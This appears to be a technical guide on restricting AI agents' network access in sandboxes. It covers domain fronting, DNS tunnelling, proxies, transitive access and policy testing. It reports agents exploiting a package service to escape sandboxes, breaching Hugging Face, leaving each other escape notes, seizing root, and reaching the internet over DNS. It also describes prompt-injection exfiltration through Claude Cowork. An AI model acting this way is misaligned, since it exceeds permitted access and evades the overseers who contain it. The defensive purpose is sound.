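A server-name filter can distinguish between sites that share an address, and it keeps working when a site's address changes. AWS's *Control which domains your AI agents can access* (2026) uses this method for AgentCore, the company's service for running agents. AWS calls it "the first layer of a defense-in-depth approach".

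Domain filtering needs further layers because the program in the sandbox writes the server name that the filter checks. AWS's *Stateful domain list rule groups in Amazon Network Firewall* explains that the firewall's domain rules normally use the server name for encrypted traffic and the HTTP host for unencrypted traffic, and ignore the IP address. A connection to any server would therefore satisfy the rule for `test.pay.example` if the program gave that name.

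AWS recommends adding its DNS filter because an agent could look up a blocked domain and then connect directly to its IP address. The filter stops the agent from getting the address from the resolver, but a malicious package may already contain an address. Checking that the address belongs to the stated domain is a stronger remedy.

AWS added this check to its firewall on 21 October 2026, according to its revision history. Until then, customers who wanted to check addresses had to write separate rules. The new option allows a connection only if the server name is on the list and AWS's resolver has supplied the destination address for that domain. AWS says this blocks a client that states an approved name but connects to an address the resolver didn't supply for it.

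The option has to be combined with a rule on the server name or HTTP host. AWS warns that an allowlist using only the resolved address permits matching traffic but does not block anything else. Such an allowlist also permits every protocol at the matching address, so it brings back the problem of shared hosting.

A smaller gap exists because a program has to open a basic connection to the server before it can send the TLS server name. A filter that waits for the name may therefore let the first packets through. AWS (2025) describes this as a narrow window that a sophisticated attacker might try to use, and closed it with session holding, in which the firewall does not forward the opening packets to the destination until it has checked the name.

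Server-name filters do not work for traffic without TLS. Vercel offers IP address ranges for that traffic, but they have the same weaknesses as any address rule. AWS's ordinary domain lists inspect only web traffic, encrypted or not, so operators need separate rules to block other protocols.

### Domain fronting

Domain fronting, the mismatch between TLS server name and HTTP host that the sandbox vendors warn about, is possible even if the IP address is a correct one for the server name. A shared platform uses the server name to choose which certificate to present and the HTTP host to choose which customer's site should answer, and it may not compare the two.

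The hosting platform is in the best position to prevent this because it can read both names. Under the HTTP standard, a server can return a 421 Misdirected Request error when a request arrives on a connection that was not meant for that host. But the sandbox operator cannot make the platform use it.

A proxy that decrypts the traffic can make the comparison itself. But it should allow for legitimate mismatches, because HTTP/2, a widely used version of the web protocol, lets a client reuse one connection for several hosts if the certificate covers all of them. Refusing every mismatch may interrupt ordinary programs. If the proxy returns a 421 error, a well-written client opens a new connection with the right server name.

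Exempting a host from decryption also removes this protection. In the March 2026 version of its sandbox, Docker let customers exempt programs that did not accept the proxy's certificate, and warned that the proxy could not detect domain fronting in exempt traffic.

Without decryption, the operator can reduce the risk by approving hosts that don't share infrastructure with strangers' sites. For example, a payment provider that runs its own servers doesn't host other companies' websites on them. A dedicated domain name doesn't guarantee separate infrastructure, because it may still lead to a shared delivery network.

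### A proxy that looks up the name itself

An egress proxy looks up the address itself, so the program can't pair an approved name with an address it chose. If the provider moves its test system, the proxy gets the new address at the next lookup.

Even when a domain name is approved, the proxy has to check the address it resolves to, because whoever controls the name's DNS records can point it at any address, including one inside the operator's own network. The proxy may be able to reach administration pages or cloud credential services that the sandbox cannot, so the sandbox could reach them through the proxy. A wildcard makes this more likely, since strangers may control some of the names it covers.

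Docker's March 2026 guide describes an exception that can weaken this protection. The proxy blocked private addresses by default, but the guide stated that explicitly allowed hosts skipped the address check "for performance". Elsewhere, the guide said that the proxy checked the addresses of allowed domains too. An operator can test this by approving a name the company owns, pointing it at a harmless internal test server, and checking whether the proxy refuses the connection.

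The proxy should also connect to the address it checked, as the one in *Tracekit Box* does. If it looks up the name again, it may get a different address and connect to it without checking it.

After the proxy opens the connection, the program sends its own TLS opening message, which may name a different host at the same address. Anthropic acknowledges that Claude Code's built-in proxy has this weakness. A proxy can partly fix this without decryption by comparing the requested host with the TLS server name, but it must decrypt the request to check the HTTP host too.

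Some programs cannot use a proxy, and Docker's March 2026 version blocked any outside connection that did not use HTTP or HTTPS. Refusing internal addresses can also break legitimate work, for example when a company has a private link to its payment provider and the approved name is supposed to resolve to an internal address. The operator can make an exception for that one name, address and port rather than turn the check off.

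### The four designs compared

| Design | What it checks | Mismatch it misses | What breaks in normal use | Check that closes the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resolver filter | Name looked up | A connection to an address the resolver never supplied | Aliases that lead to unlisted names | Block other resolvers, and allow only addresses from approved answers |
| Scheduled address rules | Address contacted | A different site at the same address | Services that change address between lookups | Learn addresses from the sandbox's own lookups, and check the server name |
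| Server-name filter | Name in the TLS opening message | An unrelated address, or a different HTTP host | Traffic without TLS, and encrypted server names | Match the address to an approved lookup, and compare the HTTP host after decryption |
| Proxy that looks up the name | Requested name | An internal address, or a different server name or HTTP host | Programs that cannot use a proxy, and private services | Refuse internal addresses, compare the server name, and compare the HTTP host after decryption |

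The proxy has an advantage because it chooses the address itself, while the other designs have to check an address that the program chose. AWS's new option reduces this advantage and suits companies that want their programs to keep connecting directly. For the payment company, whose agent uses ordinary web interfaces, a proxy is simpler.

### How name lookup can carry data

A sandbox can leak data through DNS lookups without connecting to any outside server. If a resolver doesn't know the answer to a query, it sends the name being looked up to the name server responsible for that domain, which the domain's owner usually controls. If a hostile program puts part of a secret in the name, the owner receives it, even if the lookup fails.

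Engineers call this DNS tunnelling. AWS describes it as a way for attackers to take data from a client without making a network connection to it. A domain name can contain about 250 characters, enough for many passwords and access keys. Sending a large source-code project would take many queries, so it would be easier to notice. DNS answers can also carry data back into the sandbox, including instructions for a program already running there.

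Blocking unapproved connections does not stop data from leaving through DNS queries if the resolver still looks up every name. The sandbox should therefore use only a resolver that refuses unapproved names before contacting any outside name server. If the resolver forwards a query and then withholds the answer, any data encoded in the name has already left the sandbox.

Exact names matter even more here than in a web filter. If the list contains only `test.pay.example`, the resolver refuses the query when a program adds anything to the name. If the list contains `*.pay.example`, the resolver may forward whatever text the program puts in place of the asterisk to the payment provider's name servers. The provider is unlikely to collect that text, but some hosting companies let customers run name servers for their own subdomains, and a wildcard for such a company's domain could send the text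 to a stranger.

The domain-aware policies in Kubernetes need the same care. Podala Narasimha's design allows agents to contact the cluster's resolver, which they need to look up outside names. This permission does not limit which names the resolver will look up, so the operator has to restrict those as well.

AWS also sells rules that detect signs of tunnelling and either block the query or raise an alert. They help an operator who can't list every name in advance, or whose list includes wildcards. However, they depend on recognising suspicious queries, and sending one short secret produces few signs of tunnelling. A resolver that allows only exact names refuses any unlisted query, suspicious or not.

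If all outside traffic goes through a proxy that looks up names itself, the sandbox may not need a resolver for outside names. Like the resolver, the proxy must then check each name against the list before looking it up. Docker's March 2026 guide describes this order, with the proxy stopping a request to a blocked host before making any connection.

### What encryption hides from a filter

Two common ways for a program to encrypt its lookups are DNS over TLS and DNS over HTTPS. Both hide the domain name from filters between the program and the resolver, but the resolver can still read it. DNS over TLS has its own port, 853, which a firewall can easily block. DNS over HTTPS uses the same port as encrypted web traffic and looks much like a visit to a website.

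Under default deny, the filter blocks any outside resolver the operator hasn't approved. But the operator might approve one by accident, for instance through a wildcard for a company that also runs a public resolver. E2B's rule allowing all traffic to 8.8.8.8 also allows access to Google's public resolver at that address. The resolver accepts encrypted lookups, so a filter between the sandbox and Google could not read the domain names in them.

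Encrypted lookups also interfere with filters, such as Cilium, that get addresses from DNS answers. Cilium can't read an encrypted answer, so it would block the later connection. That failure is safe but confusing, because the program has a valid address for an approved name. Programs in the sandbox should use the operator's own resolver, which can accept encrypted lookups if the operator wants to protect them on the internal network.

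Encrypted Client Hello hides the TLS server name. The readable part of the program's opening message contains a public name that belongs to the hosting company, and the encrypted part contains the name of the site the program is connecting to. The program gets the encryption key from the site's DNS records. Someone watching the route learns which hosting company the program is using, but not which of its sites.

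This helps people keep their browsing private, but it causes a problem for a server-name filter, which reads only the hosting company's public name. If that name isn't on the list, the filter blocks the connection even when the real site is approved. The operator could approve the public name, but that would also approve every other site the company serves through it.

It is safer for the operator's resolver to withhold the encryption key, because ordinary programs then send a readable server name. A hostile program may have obtained a key elsewhere, so the filter should still refuse public names that aren't on the list. Blocking every message that contains the extension is a poor alternative, because some browsers include a dummy version even when they aren't encrypting the server name.

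A proxy that decrypts traffic avoids most of this difficulty because it acts as the server for the program's connection and can then read the request. A proxy that only compares names needs the server name to be readable. If the program encrypts that name, the proxy receives the hosting company's public name instead of the requested host's, and it should refuse the connection.

### How SplitBench combines the checks

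*Who Grades the Agent?* (Houlamy, Favretto and colleagues, 2026) describes SplitBench, a system for testing coding agents without letting them interfere with their own scores. Its network design adds the checks a simple proxy lacks. An agent that can reach unapproved sites might find the answer to its task, so the team had to decide what an approved domain name permits.

The agent works in a container with no direct route to the outside. The container's private network has at most two ways out. A relay carries the agent's requests to the model provider, and if the task allows any domains, an egress proxy carries the rest of the agent's traffic.

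Besides checking the list of names, the proxy refuses an approved name that resolves to an internal address and any connection whose TLS server name gives a different host. Firewall rules that the operator installs on the machine running SplitBench also stop the relay and the proxy from contacting that machine or any private address. If a flaw in the proxy let through a request to an internal address, the firewall would still block it.

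By default, the relay forwards only requests to run the model, because a provider's interface may also offer file storage and web search. A search that runs on the provider's computers never passes through the proxy, so the domain allowlist would not apply to it.

Houlamy and colleagues conclude that an allowed name "cannot hide another destination". This is true for a different address or server name, but not for domain fronting on a shared platform, because the proxy does not decrypt traffic and so can't read the HTTP host. They acknowledge elsewhere in the paper that the proxy can't read what a connection carries, and suggest checking individual requests as a future improvement, which would require decrypting traffic inside the proxy.

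The paper's security tests provide little evidence about the network checks. The team ran 360 attempts in which an AI model tried to get a passing score without solving the task, and no successful attempt used a flaw in SplitBench. But the instructions ruled out attacks on the relay and the proxy, because the model's safeguards otherwise stopped it from taking part. The team reviewed the code of those components separately. The team could test the proxy directly by sending it one connection for each kind of mismatch, using servers the team owns, and recording which it refuses.

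### A trial refund through the checks

Suppose the payment company installs a proxy like SplitBench's. When the agent runs the refund tests, a request goes through these checks:

1. The test program asks the proxy for `test.pay.example` on port 443. The proxy finds the name and port on its list before it looks anything up.

2. The proxy looks up the name and gets a public address, so it continues. If the answer were an internal address, it would stop here.

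3. The proxy connects to that address and reads the program's TLS opening message. The server name is also `test.pay.example`, so the proxy lets the traffic through.

4. The program checks the provider's certificate and sends the refund. The proxy can't read the HTTP host or anything else in the request.

Now suppose the provider's test system shares its address with a stranger's website. The four approaches would treat the same connections differently, assuming the first three have none of the added checks.

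| Connection | Resolver filter | Address rules | Server-name filter | SplitBench's proxy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary trial refund | Passes | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| Approved server name at an unrelated address | Passes | Refused | Passes | Cannot happen, because the proxy chooses the address |
| Shared address, with the stranger's site as server name | Passes | Passes | Refused | Refused |
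| Approved address and server name, with the stranger's site as HTTP host | Passes | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| Approved name that resolves to an internal address | Passes | Passes | Passes | Refused |

In the last case, the address rules may even cause the problem, because the scheduled program would add the internal address to the firewall's list without review.

The mismatched HTTP host gets past all four filters, so the result depends on whether the hosting platform accepts it. The company can close this gap at `test.pay.example` with its existing request rules. The proxy has to decrypt that traffic to check paths and replace keys, so it can also refuse any request whose HTTP host differs from the approved name.

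Whether to decrypt traffic to the model endpoint is a harder decision, because decryption would expose the agent's prompts, and the source code in them, to the proxy. If the model provider confirms that its platform rejects mismatched hosts, the company can reasonably leave the traffic encrypted and rely on the name, address and server-name checks.

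## Can an approved service carry data or requests elsewhere?

Suppose the payment company's proxy works perfectly, so every connection to `code.example` ends at the code host. The host can still put the data it receives where a stranger can read it, or connect to a site the company never approved. Engineers call this transitive access, because the agent reaches a forbidden destination through a permitted service.

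Houlamy and colleagues classify both problems as "access-policy misuse", which includes using a permitted service for operations the task does not need. They compared eight setups for testing coding agents, including their own, and found that none fully prevents this misuse.

### Services that store what strangers write

An agent that follows a planted instruction can copy source code into any project, issue or shared document that the attacker can read. The company's filter records this as an ordinary connection to an approved host.

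PromptArmor's *What domains should I add to my allowlist?* (2026) gives examples from common allowlists. Engineers approve the npm registry so that agents can install packages, but anyone with a free account can publish packages there. Google Docs shares its host with Google Forms, where a visitor can submit answers by opening a URL, so even a rule that permits only read requests may let data out. PromptArmor sells security monitoring for AI products, but anyone can check the features its examples rely on.

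Rules on the path and the credential limit these outlets to the company's own project, which helps only if the project is private. simedw (2026), describing a proxy for agents, notes that a firewall can't tell an upload to a public repository from one to a private repository. A path rule can do so only if the engineer knows which projects are public, so the agent's token should not allow it to change a project's visibility. For a public project, it is safer to block all uploads by the agent and have an outside program submit the changes after review.

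### Model providers and shared accounts

A model provider's customers usually connect to the same host name, and the key in each request determines which account the request uses. Approving Anthropic's API therefore permits, in simedw's words, "every model, every operation, every credential".

Operators can rarely leave the model endpoint off the list if the agent program runs inside the sandbox. *Permission Denied* (2026), which evaluates coding agents under strict policies, uses a list of 205 approved domains adapted from the default for Claude Code on the web. The list includes a wildcard for OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many companies' models. Before each run, test programs try to get around the proxy, for example by contacting an address directly or using another port. These tests check for routes around the list, so passing them doesn't show that the listed services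 are safe.

Outside researchers found that Anthropic's own products could leak data through an approved model endpoint. PromptArmor's *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files* appeared in January 2026, two days after Anthropic released Claude Cowork, an agent for everyday office work. It showed that a planted instruction could make Cowork upload a user's files to an attacker's Anthropic account. The upload passed the domain check because it went to Anthropic's approved interface. The security researcher Johann Rehberger had already reported the underlying weakness in Claude's chat product.

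The attacker supplied the key for this upload, so keeping the user's keys outside the sandbox would not have prevented it. Anthropic instead restricted whose key the connection could carry. According to InfoQ's *Anthropic Details How It Contains Claude Across Web, Code, and Cowork* (2026), a proxy in Cowork's virtual machine now accepts only the session token issued to that machine.

A provider can also enforce the restriction itself. Anthropic's *Enforce network-level access control with Tenant Restrictions* describes how this works for Enterprise customers and organisations that use its developer console:

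1. The customer's proxy decrypts each request to Claude and adds a header listing the organisations it permits. It must overwrite any such header already there, or a program in the sandbox could write its own list.

2. Anthropic checks which organisation the key or login belongs to.

3. If that organisation isn't in the header, Anthropic refuses the request.

This blocks a stranger's key even if the proxy can't recognise it, but it does not limit what the agent does with the company's own account.

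That matters because a provider may offer hosted tools, such as web search or page fetching, which the company's domain list does not cover.

SplitBench's relay forwards only requests to run the model. Checking the URL path may not be enough, though, because some providers let the caller turn on web search within such a request. The payment company would need either a proxy that inspects the request body and blocks hosted tools such as web search, or an account setting that turns them off. The account setting has no effect on requests made with someone else's API key, so the company should block those too. Anthropic's proxy for Cowork also blocks headers that would make Anthropic's servers fetch something.

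### Services that fetch for their callers

A package mirror usually starts with an incomplete copy of the public registry. When a sandbox requests a package the mirror doesn't have, the mirror downloads it, stores it and returns it. Only the mirror needs internet access for this.

The arrangement is safe only if the caller can't choose where the mirror connects. A configuration option might let the caller choose, and so might server-side request forgery (SSRF), a flaw in which a server sends a request to an address the caller supplies. Some public services, such as page translators and screenshot tools, are designed to fetch a web address the caller supplies and return its contents.

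*The Mechanics of a Swarm* (2026) reconstructs how agents restricted to read requests coordinated on a third-party wiki. The agents reported reaching outside addresses almost entirely through approved public services that fetch pages for their callers. These reports appear in 4,682 page revisions under 942 names. The figures count what agents wrote, not how many requests succeeded, but they do show that this method was common.

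The most reliable control for a public fetching service is to leave it off the allowlist. An operator that runs its own mirror can set the registries in the mirror's configuration, refuse addresses supplied by callers, and give the mirror its own allowlist. A firewall on a different machine should enforce that allowlist, so that someone who takes over the mirror can't change it.

### The July 2026 incident

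OpenAI's cybersecurity evaluations ran in sandboxes with no direct internet access. The agents installed software through JFrog's Artifactory, a package service that OpenAI hosted on its own network. OpenAI had given Artifactory internet access only so it could download packages.

In July 2026, agents exploited previously unknown flaws in Artifactory to make it send requests for them, reached the internet, and broke into Hugging Face's systems while looking for answers to their evaluation tasks.

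OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) has more outside support than most companies' accounts of their own failures. OpenAI brought in the security company CrowdStrike to check key findings. Hugging Face had found the host name of OpenAI's Artifactory service in its own investigation, and JFrog confirmed the flaws and released fixes.

The agents had begun misusing Artifactory, the package service, in May, without exploiting any flaw. OpenAI had given many sandboxes the same credential for installing packages, and that credential also let them write files. Agents in separate runs left each other notes in these files, so the service stored messages as well as providing a route to the internet. Agents later used the notes to share ways of getting out of their sandboxes.

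After an outage on 4 July, OpenAI rebuilt the service. It removed the shared credential from new workloads, blocked the vulnerable paths and restricted the types of request that agents could make. Less than 47 hours after the rebuilt service came online, agents had regained internet access through a different flaw. They soon resumed exchanging notes by putting messages in folder names, which required no login.

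That sequence weakens the argument in JFrog's *Fast Remediation Is the New Trust Model* (2026) that repair speed is now the leading factor in security. JFrog reports that OpenAI was running a fully patched system less than two days after the first security event. Fast repairs help, but a patch fixes only a flaw that somebody has found. On 25 August, JFrog published an advisory for another SSRF flaw in Artifactory. JFrog's other lesson from the incident, that operators must assume agents will find and use any resource they can reach, is more useful here.

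### OpenAI's network plan

OpenAI's August plan extends network restrictions to the services around the sandbox. High-risk workloads must not have internet access, either directly or through another service, but they may use a service that supplies cached internet content. Other research workloads may use that service to fetch live pages only if OpenAI approves the case. OpenAI's later offline design for frontier training is stricter.

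A web cache that fetches live pages needs the same scrutiny as a package mirror. In May, agents in an unrelated workload created a Hugging Face repository through OpenAI's existing web cache, using login tokens that other people had exposed online. Limiting such a cache to read requests and removing callers' credentials would block ordinary writes like this, provided the sites it contacts don't change data in response to read requests.

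The plan also requires OpenAI to isolate, restrict or replace any supporting service that high-risk workloads can reach. OpenAI says that compromising one workload or supporting service should not by itself give access to the internet. For a package mirror, this means limiting its own outbound connections. If a mirror can contact only two registry hosts, an intruder could still take it over but could not use it to connect directly to any other website.

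High-risk sandboxes get two separate layers of network isolation, one at the sandbox and one at the wider cluster of machines. One layer is not enough because an agent with root access, meaning full control, in the virtual machine that hosts its sandbox may be able to change network rules enforced on that machine. In the incident, two agents independently gained this access on 9 July.

It also shows how a second layer can fail. After one of those agents gained root access, it tried to reach the internet directly, and OpenAI's outbound controls blocked it. The agent then went through Artifactory, which the controls allowed. If both layers make an exception for the same package service, an agent can use one flaw in that service to get past both. Two layers that each fail 1% of the time could then fail together more often than the 0.01% expected if their failures were unrelated. The outer layer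 therefore has to restrict the package service as well as the sandbox.

OpenAI also plans to prevent workloads and compromised services from changing their own network boundaries. On 19 July, agents with stolen credentials created public entry points to OpenAI's cloud network. A firewall would be harder to change in this way if it were managed with credentials that the sandbox and its supporting services never hold.

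Giving each sandbox its own read-only credential that expires with the task limits what one agent can do with another's access. It also lets the operator trace a request to one run and cancel that run's access without interrupting the others. The folder-name messages show that the service must also refuse anonymous writes. The operator should clear out old files and replace any exposed keys. On 19 July, agents in a separate evaluation regained administrator access with key material that earlier agents had left in a part of Artifactory anyone could read.

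### Counting what the agent can reach

The payment company can draw its allowlist as a graph, with a line wherever one system can send data or requests to another. Suppose the model provider offers a hosted page fetcher and each service has only the features already described.

```
sandbox
 ├── index.example
 ├── files.example
 ├── code.example
 │    ├── strangers' projects
 │    └── public web (project imports)
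 ├── model.example
 │    ├── strangers' accounts
 │    └── public web (hosted page fetcher)
 └── test.pay.example
      ├── strangers' test accounts
      └── public web (notifications)
```

The agent can reach five hosts directly. Through those hosts, it can reach strangers' accounts on three services, and it has three routes to the public web. The two package hosts only serve downloads, so they give it no further access.

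The company can use the same method to compare its other designs.

| Arrangement | Hosts at one step | Services with strangers' accounts | Routes to the public web |
|---|---|---|---|
| One shared list | 5 | 3 | 3 |
| Operational list | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Operational list with request rules | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Build list with the public registry | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Build list with an unrestricted mirror | 2 | 1 | 2 |
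| Build list with a mirror limited to the registry | 2 | 1 | 1 |

Separating the environments cuts the number of hosts the agent can connect to directly from five to two, but the agent can still reach the public web through both. The proxy prevents this with request rules that substitute the company's keys, reject hosted tools and block changes to the notification address.

Replacing the public registry with an unrestricted mirror shortens the build environment's allowlist but adds a route to the public web, so counting only the list's entries would make the change look like an improvement. Limiting the mirror's own egress removes that route.

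Some routes, such as a project import, can bring a page back to the agent, while others, such as a notification, may only send data out. A route can also have more than two steps. For example, if the agent uploads a change to the company's own project, the code host may start automated tests on a machine with internet access. The company should require approval before those tests run on an agent's changes.

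The table also assumes that each service works as documented, but Artifactory did not. An engineer should therefore redraw the graph assuming that an attacker fully controls each service. In that version, all three public services lead to the whole internet, regardless of the company's request rules. The company can restrict its own mirror, though not a payment provider's servers.

### Do these routes defeat allowlists?

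According to *The Mechanics of a Swarm*, an allowlist can't limit which sites an agent reaches if an approved host fetches any address on request. Houlamy and colleagues observe that restricting destinations alone would not have prevented the notes in Artifactory or the escape through it. Most agents need at least one service that stores or fetches data, so someone could conclude that allowlists are useless.

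The operator should also limit the approved service itself. Anthropic kept its own interface on Cowork's allowlist but restricted the token, and OpenAI's August plan combines approved destinations with limits on supporting services. These limits are worthwhile only with an allowlist, because an agent that can contact any server can bypass a restricted service such as a mirror.

The incident is strong evidence against relying on a domain list alone. It is weaker evidence against limiting what the listed services can do, because the fixes OpenAI describes for 5 and 6 July dealt with credentials, vulnerable paths and request types, but did not restrict where Artifactory itself could connect. The reply is most convincing for services the operator runs. With a public service, the operator can restrict its own requests but has to trust the provider to prevent flaws and keep accounts separate, which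 may be too much trust when the model is as capable as those in the incident.

To test this directly, researchers could give the same agents the same tasks in three environments: one with a domain list alone, one with the same list and limits on each service, and one with no outside connections. They would plant a known type of flaw in the package service, set up their own outside server, and count how many runs reached that server. If limits on the services brought the count close to that of the offline environment, the reply would be right. If agents still reached the server about as often as with the list alone, the case for abandoning live connections would be much stronger.

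Incident records could also help if investigators noted whether each escape used a documented feature, a stranger's credential or an unknown flaw. Request rules and account restrictions can address the first two, but unknown flaws in public services would favour working offline. OpenAI's later red-teaming supports the sceptics, because it found flaws in almost every supporting service the company had kept. Repeating the red-teaming with the same effort under OpenAI's tighter network restrictions would show how much those restrictions help.

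## Is the written rule the rule in force?

The payment company's operational list has two entries. An engineer can read the file to learn what the company meant to permit, but a program in the sandbox may still be able to reach a third host, depending on how the software interprets the file and which traffic it filters.

### Lists that software misreads

An early version of Anthropic's sandbox runtime, the standalone package for isolating programs, did not enforce network isolation if the policy listed no approved domains. According to GitLab's *Anthropic Sandbox Runtime Incorrectly Implemented Network Sandboxing*, sandboxed code could then make requests outside the sandbox. Version 0.0.16 fixed this.

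An empty allowlist can mean that the operator permits no domains or that nobody has written a policy yet. In this case, users who gave the runtime an empty list to block all domains could end up with no network restriction. A test with one approved domain would not have revealed the fault, so operators should also test an empty list.

Software can also apply a list exactly as documented and still surprise the person who wrote it. According to GitHub, a plain domain entry in its Copilot agent's firewall covers all its subdomains, whereas Docker and Vercel require a wildcard for that. The payment company's engineer had deliberately removed the subdomains where users publish websites, but copying `code.example` into Copilot's list would allow them again. Entering a full web address instead limits access to that host and path.

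### Traffic outside the rule

On 20 September 2026, an agent in an OpenAI training sandbox that was supposed to be offline used DNS to reach a public chatbot. The web proxy had blocked a direct request, but the sandbox's resolver could still contact the internet, and DNS lookups can carry data. Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* reports that OpenAI's safety case had assumed the model could not reach the live internet.

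OpenAI added blocks at two independent layers and limited DNS queries to approved domains and record types (the kinds of data a DNS answer can hold). "No internet access" is written as a single rule, but operators often enforce it with a different control for each protocol, so a successful test of the web proxy doesn't show that the DNS resolver is also restricted.

Sometimes no network restriction is in force at all. Irregular, a company that tests AI models, ran hacking exercises with OpenAI's models in an environment that was supposed to be isolated. According to OpenAI's account, quoted by Willison (2026), a misconfiguration had left the environment connected to the internet. The fictional target in one exercise had the same name as a real domain, and the model exploited the real website.

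Sending a test request to a server Irregular owned before the first exercise could have revealed the connection. Giving the fictional target a domain name with a reserved ending such as `.example` would have prevented the name clash.

Insurance Journal's *AI Firms Debate Putting Cyber Tests Online After Model Hacks* (2026) reports that Irregular is working with others on new testing standards. Its chief executive, Dan Lahav, has suggested that some models may need controlled access to realistic online environments. Testers would then need to check which connections succeed, because a working internet connection would no longer indicate a fault.

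### Programs outside the filter

Copilot's firewall works only inside the environment that GitHub Actions, GitHub's automation service, provides for the agent, and it doesn't cover setup steps or MCP servers. GitHub warns that sophisticated attacks may bypass the firewall and advises customers not to treat it as a comprehensive security solution. Copilot code review has separate firewall settings, so an administrator who tightens the coding agent's list must also check the reviewer's.

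Even related products can differ in what they cover. According to *GitHub Copilot Sandboxing*, the local sandbox in Copilot's command-line version, which is still in public preview, runs local MCP servers inside its boundary. An engineer who tested that version and then moved to the hosted agent could wrongly assume that those servers were covered there too.

Docker's commands don't work in Claude Code's sandbox, and some tools written in Go fail certificate checks there on macOS, so Anthropic suggests listing these programs to run outside it. The "computer use" feature, which lets Claude open applications and control the screen, also runs on the user's desktop rather than in the sandbox.

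Programs on the same machine can communicate through Unix sockets, which don't use the network. Anthropic warns that access to Docker's socket effectively gives a program access to the host computer, where the sandbox's domain rules no longer apply. On Linux, Claude Code needs an optional component to block these sockets, so the operator should check that it is installed even if the domain list is correct.

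The payment company can find such gaps by listing every program that runs during a task, what starts it and which control covers its traffic. OpenAI did something similar on a larger scale after the July incident. It paused frontier models in its research clusters if they could execute code or use tools with internet access, and says it then assessed each workload individually.

### Testing refusals

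An operator can verify the policy by sending harmless requests that it ought to refuse. The payment company first sets up a web server and a name server on the public internet, both under a domain it owns and has not approved. It then runs these tests from inside the sandbox:

| Test | Correct result | Fault it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Create a trial refund | Passes | A broken network that makes every refusal test appear successful |
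| Contact the company's outside web server | Refused | A missing or misread list |
| Contact that server over IPv6 and without HTTP | Refused | Rules that cover only some protocols |
| Look up an unapproved name | No query reaches the company's name server | A resolver that forwards every name |
| Contact the outside server from an MCP server and a background program | Refused | A filter that covers only some programs |
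| Contact `files.example` after the build, including over an old connection | Refused | Build access that continues into operation |
| Contact any host with an empty list | Refused | An empty list treated as no policy |
| Contact any host after the proxy stops | Refused | A filter that lets traffic through when it fails |
| Change the policy from inside the sandbox | Refused | Rules the agent can edit |

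The engineer should run the tests in each stage with that stage's allowlist. For example, a request to `files.example` should succeed during the build and fail once the agent starts work.

An error message inside the sandbox is weak evidence that the filter worked, because the outside server may be down or the reply may be slow. In the September incident, some of the agent's queries timed out even though the DNS route was open. The engineer should check that the outside servers accept connections from an ordinary computer, then look in the servers' logs for anything that arrived from the sandbox.

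These tests need repeating after every change to the list, the sandbox software, the base image or the provider's service. GitHub's *Network configuration changes for Copilot coding agent* (2026) announced changes that took effect on 27 February for teams using certain self-hosted machines or private networks. GitHub emailed only customers who had run the agent on such a setup in the previous 60 days, so a team that had last used it before then would have had to learn of the change some other way. Running the tests automatically whenever a sandbox starts would catch a harmful change even if nobody had read the announcement.

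### When the filter fails

A filter fails closed if it blocks traffic when it can't apply its rules, and fails open if it lets the traffic through. Claude Code fails open by default if its sandbox can't start, but Anthropic's `failIfUnavailable` setting stops Claude Code from starting in that case. The setting matters in an organisation with Windows laptops, because the sandbox doesn't run directly on Windows.

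The simplest way to make a proxy fail closed is to give the sandbox no other route out. If the proxy crashes, the agent loses its connection until somebody restarts the proxy. The engineer should test this at startup and in the middle of a task, since a program that loses its proxy might try a direct connection.

The agent also must not be able to change the policy by editing the rules or using an administrator's credential. At startup, the company can compare a hash of the policy the filter has loaded with a hash of the reviewed version. This detects an unexpected edit or an outdated file, but not a filter that misreads the correct file.

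### Alerts that lead to action

A refused request can be an early warning, as the web proxy's refusal could have been in September.

OpenAI's monitoring flagged the behaviour in less than 15 minutes, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI aísla de Internet el entrenamiento de sus modelos más avanzados* (2026). The Straits Times' *OpenAI sandbox failure allows AI agent to gain internet access* reports that a reviewer acknowledged the alert within three minutes, but the training run did not stop automatically as it should have. Business Standard reports that people were confused about whether it should have stopped, and that somebody shut it down manually about two and a half hours after the acknowledgement.

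Detecting the problem therefore took less time than responding to it. OpenAI had also noticed warning signs before the July attack on Hugging Face. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that an internal team saw agents using the internet without permission a month before on-call staff decided that an evaluation did not need to stop. OpenAI later acknowledged that some early signals could have prompted a faster response.

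An operator can avoid some of this delay by deciding in advance what each alert requires. At the payment company, one refused request to the installer's usage-reporting service needs only a log entry. If the same run then tries an unapproved resolver or another protocol, the system should pause it and notify an engineer. If any test or agent traffic reaches an unapproved server, the system should stop the run before anyone investigates the cause. The company should also test the automatic stop by deliberately triggering the alert and timing how long the sandbox keeps running.

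Monitoring can have coverage gaps too. Campus Technology's *OpenAI Pumps Brakes on Frontier AI Training After Hugging Face Breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI had concentrated its monitoring on internal use of frontier models and frontier reinforcement learning, and did not monitor every workload that used tools. It later widened the coverage. An operator's list of programs should therefore show which ones the filter covers and which generate alerts.

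### How much a second layer helps

Suppose a larger company starts 10,000 sandboxes a year, each behind a proxy and a separate firewall. The proxy starts without its rules in 2% of launches, and the firewall in 5%. An agent can get out only if both fail in the same launch.

The chance that both the proxy and the firewall fail is the chance that the proxy fails multiplied by the chance that the firewall fails when the proxy has failed. If the failures are independent, the second figure is still 5%, so the firewall is also open in 10 of the 200 launches in which the proxy fails.

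Now suppose both layers load their rules from the same settings file, and a damaged file causes 60 of the proxy's 200 failures. The firewall fails in all 60 of those launches and in 5% of the other 140, or seven more. The company then has 67 open sandboxes instead of 10.

| Arrangement | Launches with both layers open |
|---|---|
| Independent failures | 10 |
| Shared settings file | 67 |
| Shared file, with the firewall's other failures cut from 5% to 1% | About 61 |

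Improving the firewall barely helps because the shared file causes most of the joint failures. Giving each layer its own file would help far more, as long as the company doesn't generate both files from the same faulty source. Two layers can also share an administrator account, a host machine or, as in July, an exception for the same package service.

The company should test each layer with the other set to allow all traffic. If the layers fail independently, a test of both together would let traffic out in only one of 1,000 launches, even though the proxy fails in 20, because the firewall would hide the other 19 failures. The company should also record both layers' results for every launch, because separate failure rates don't show how often both layers fail together.

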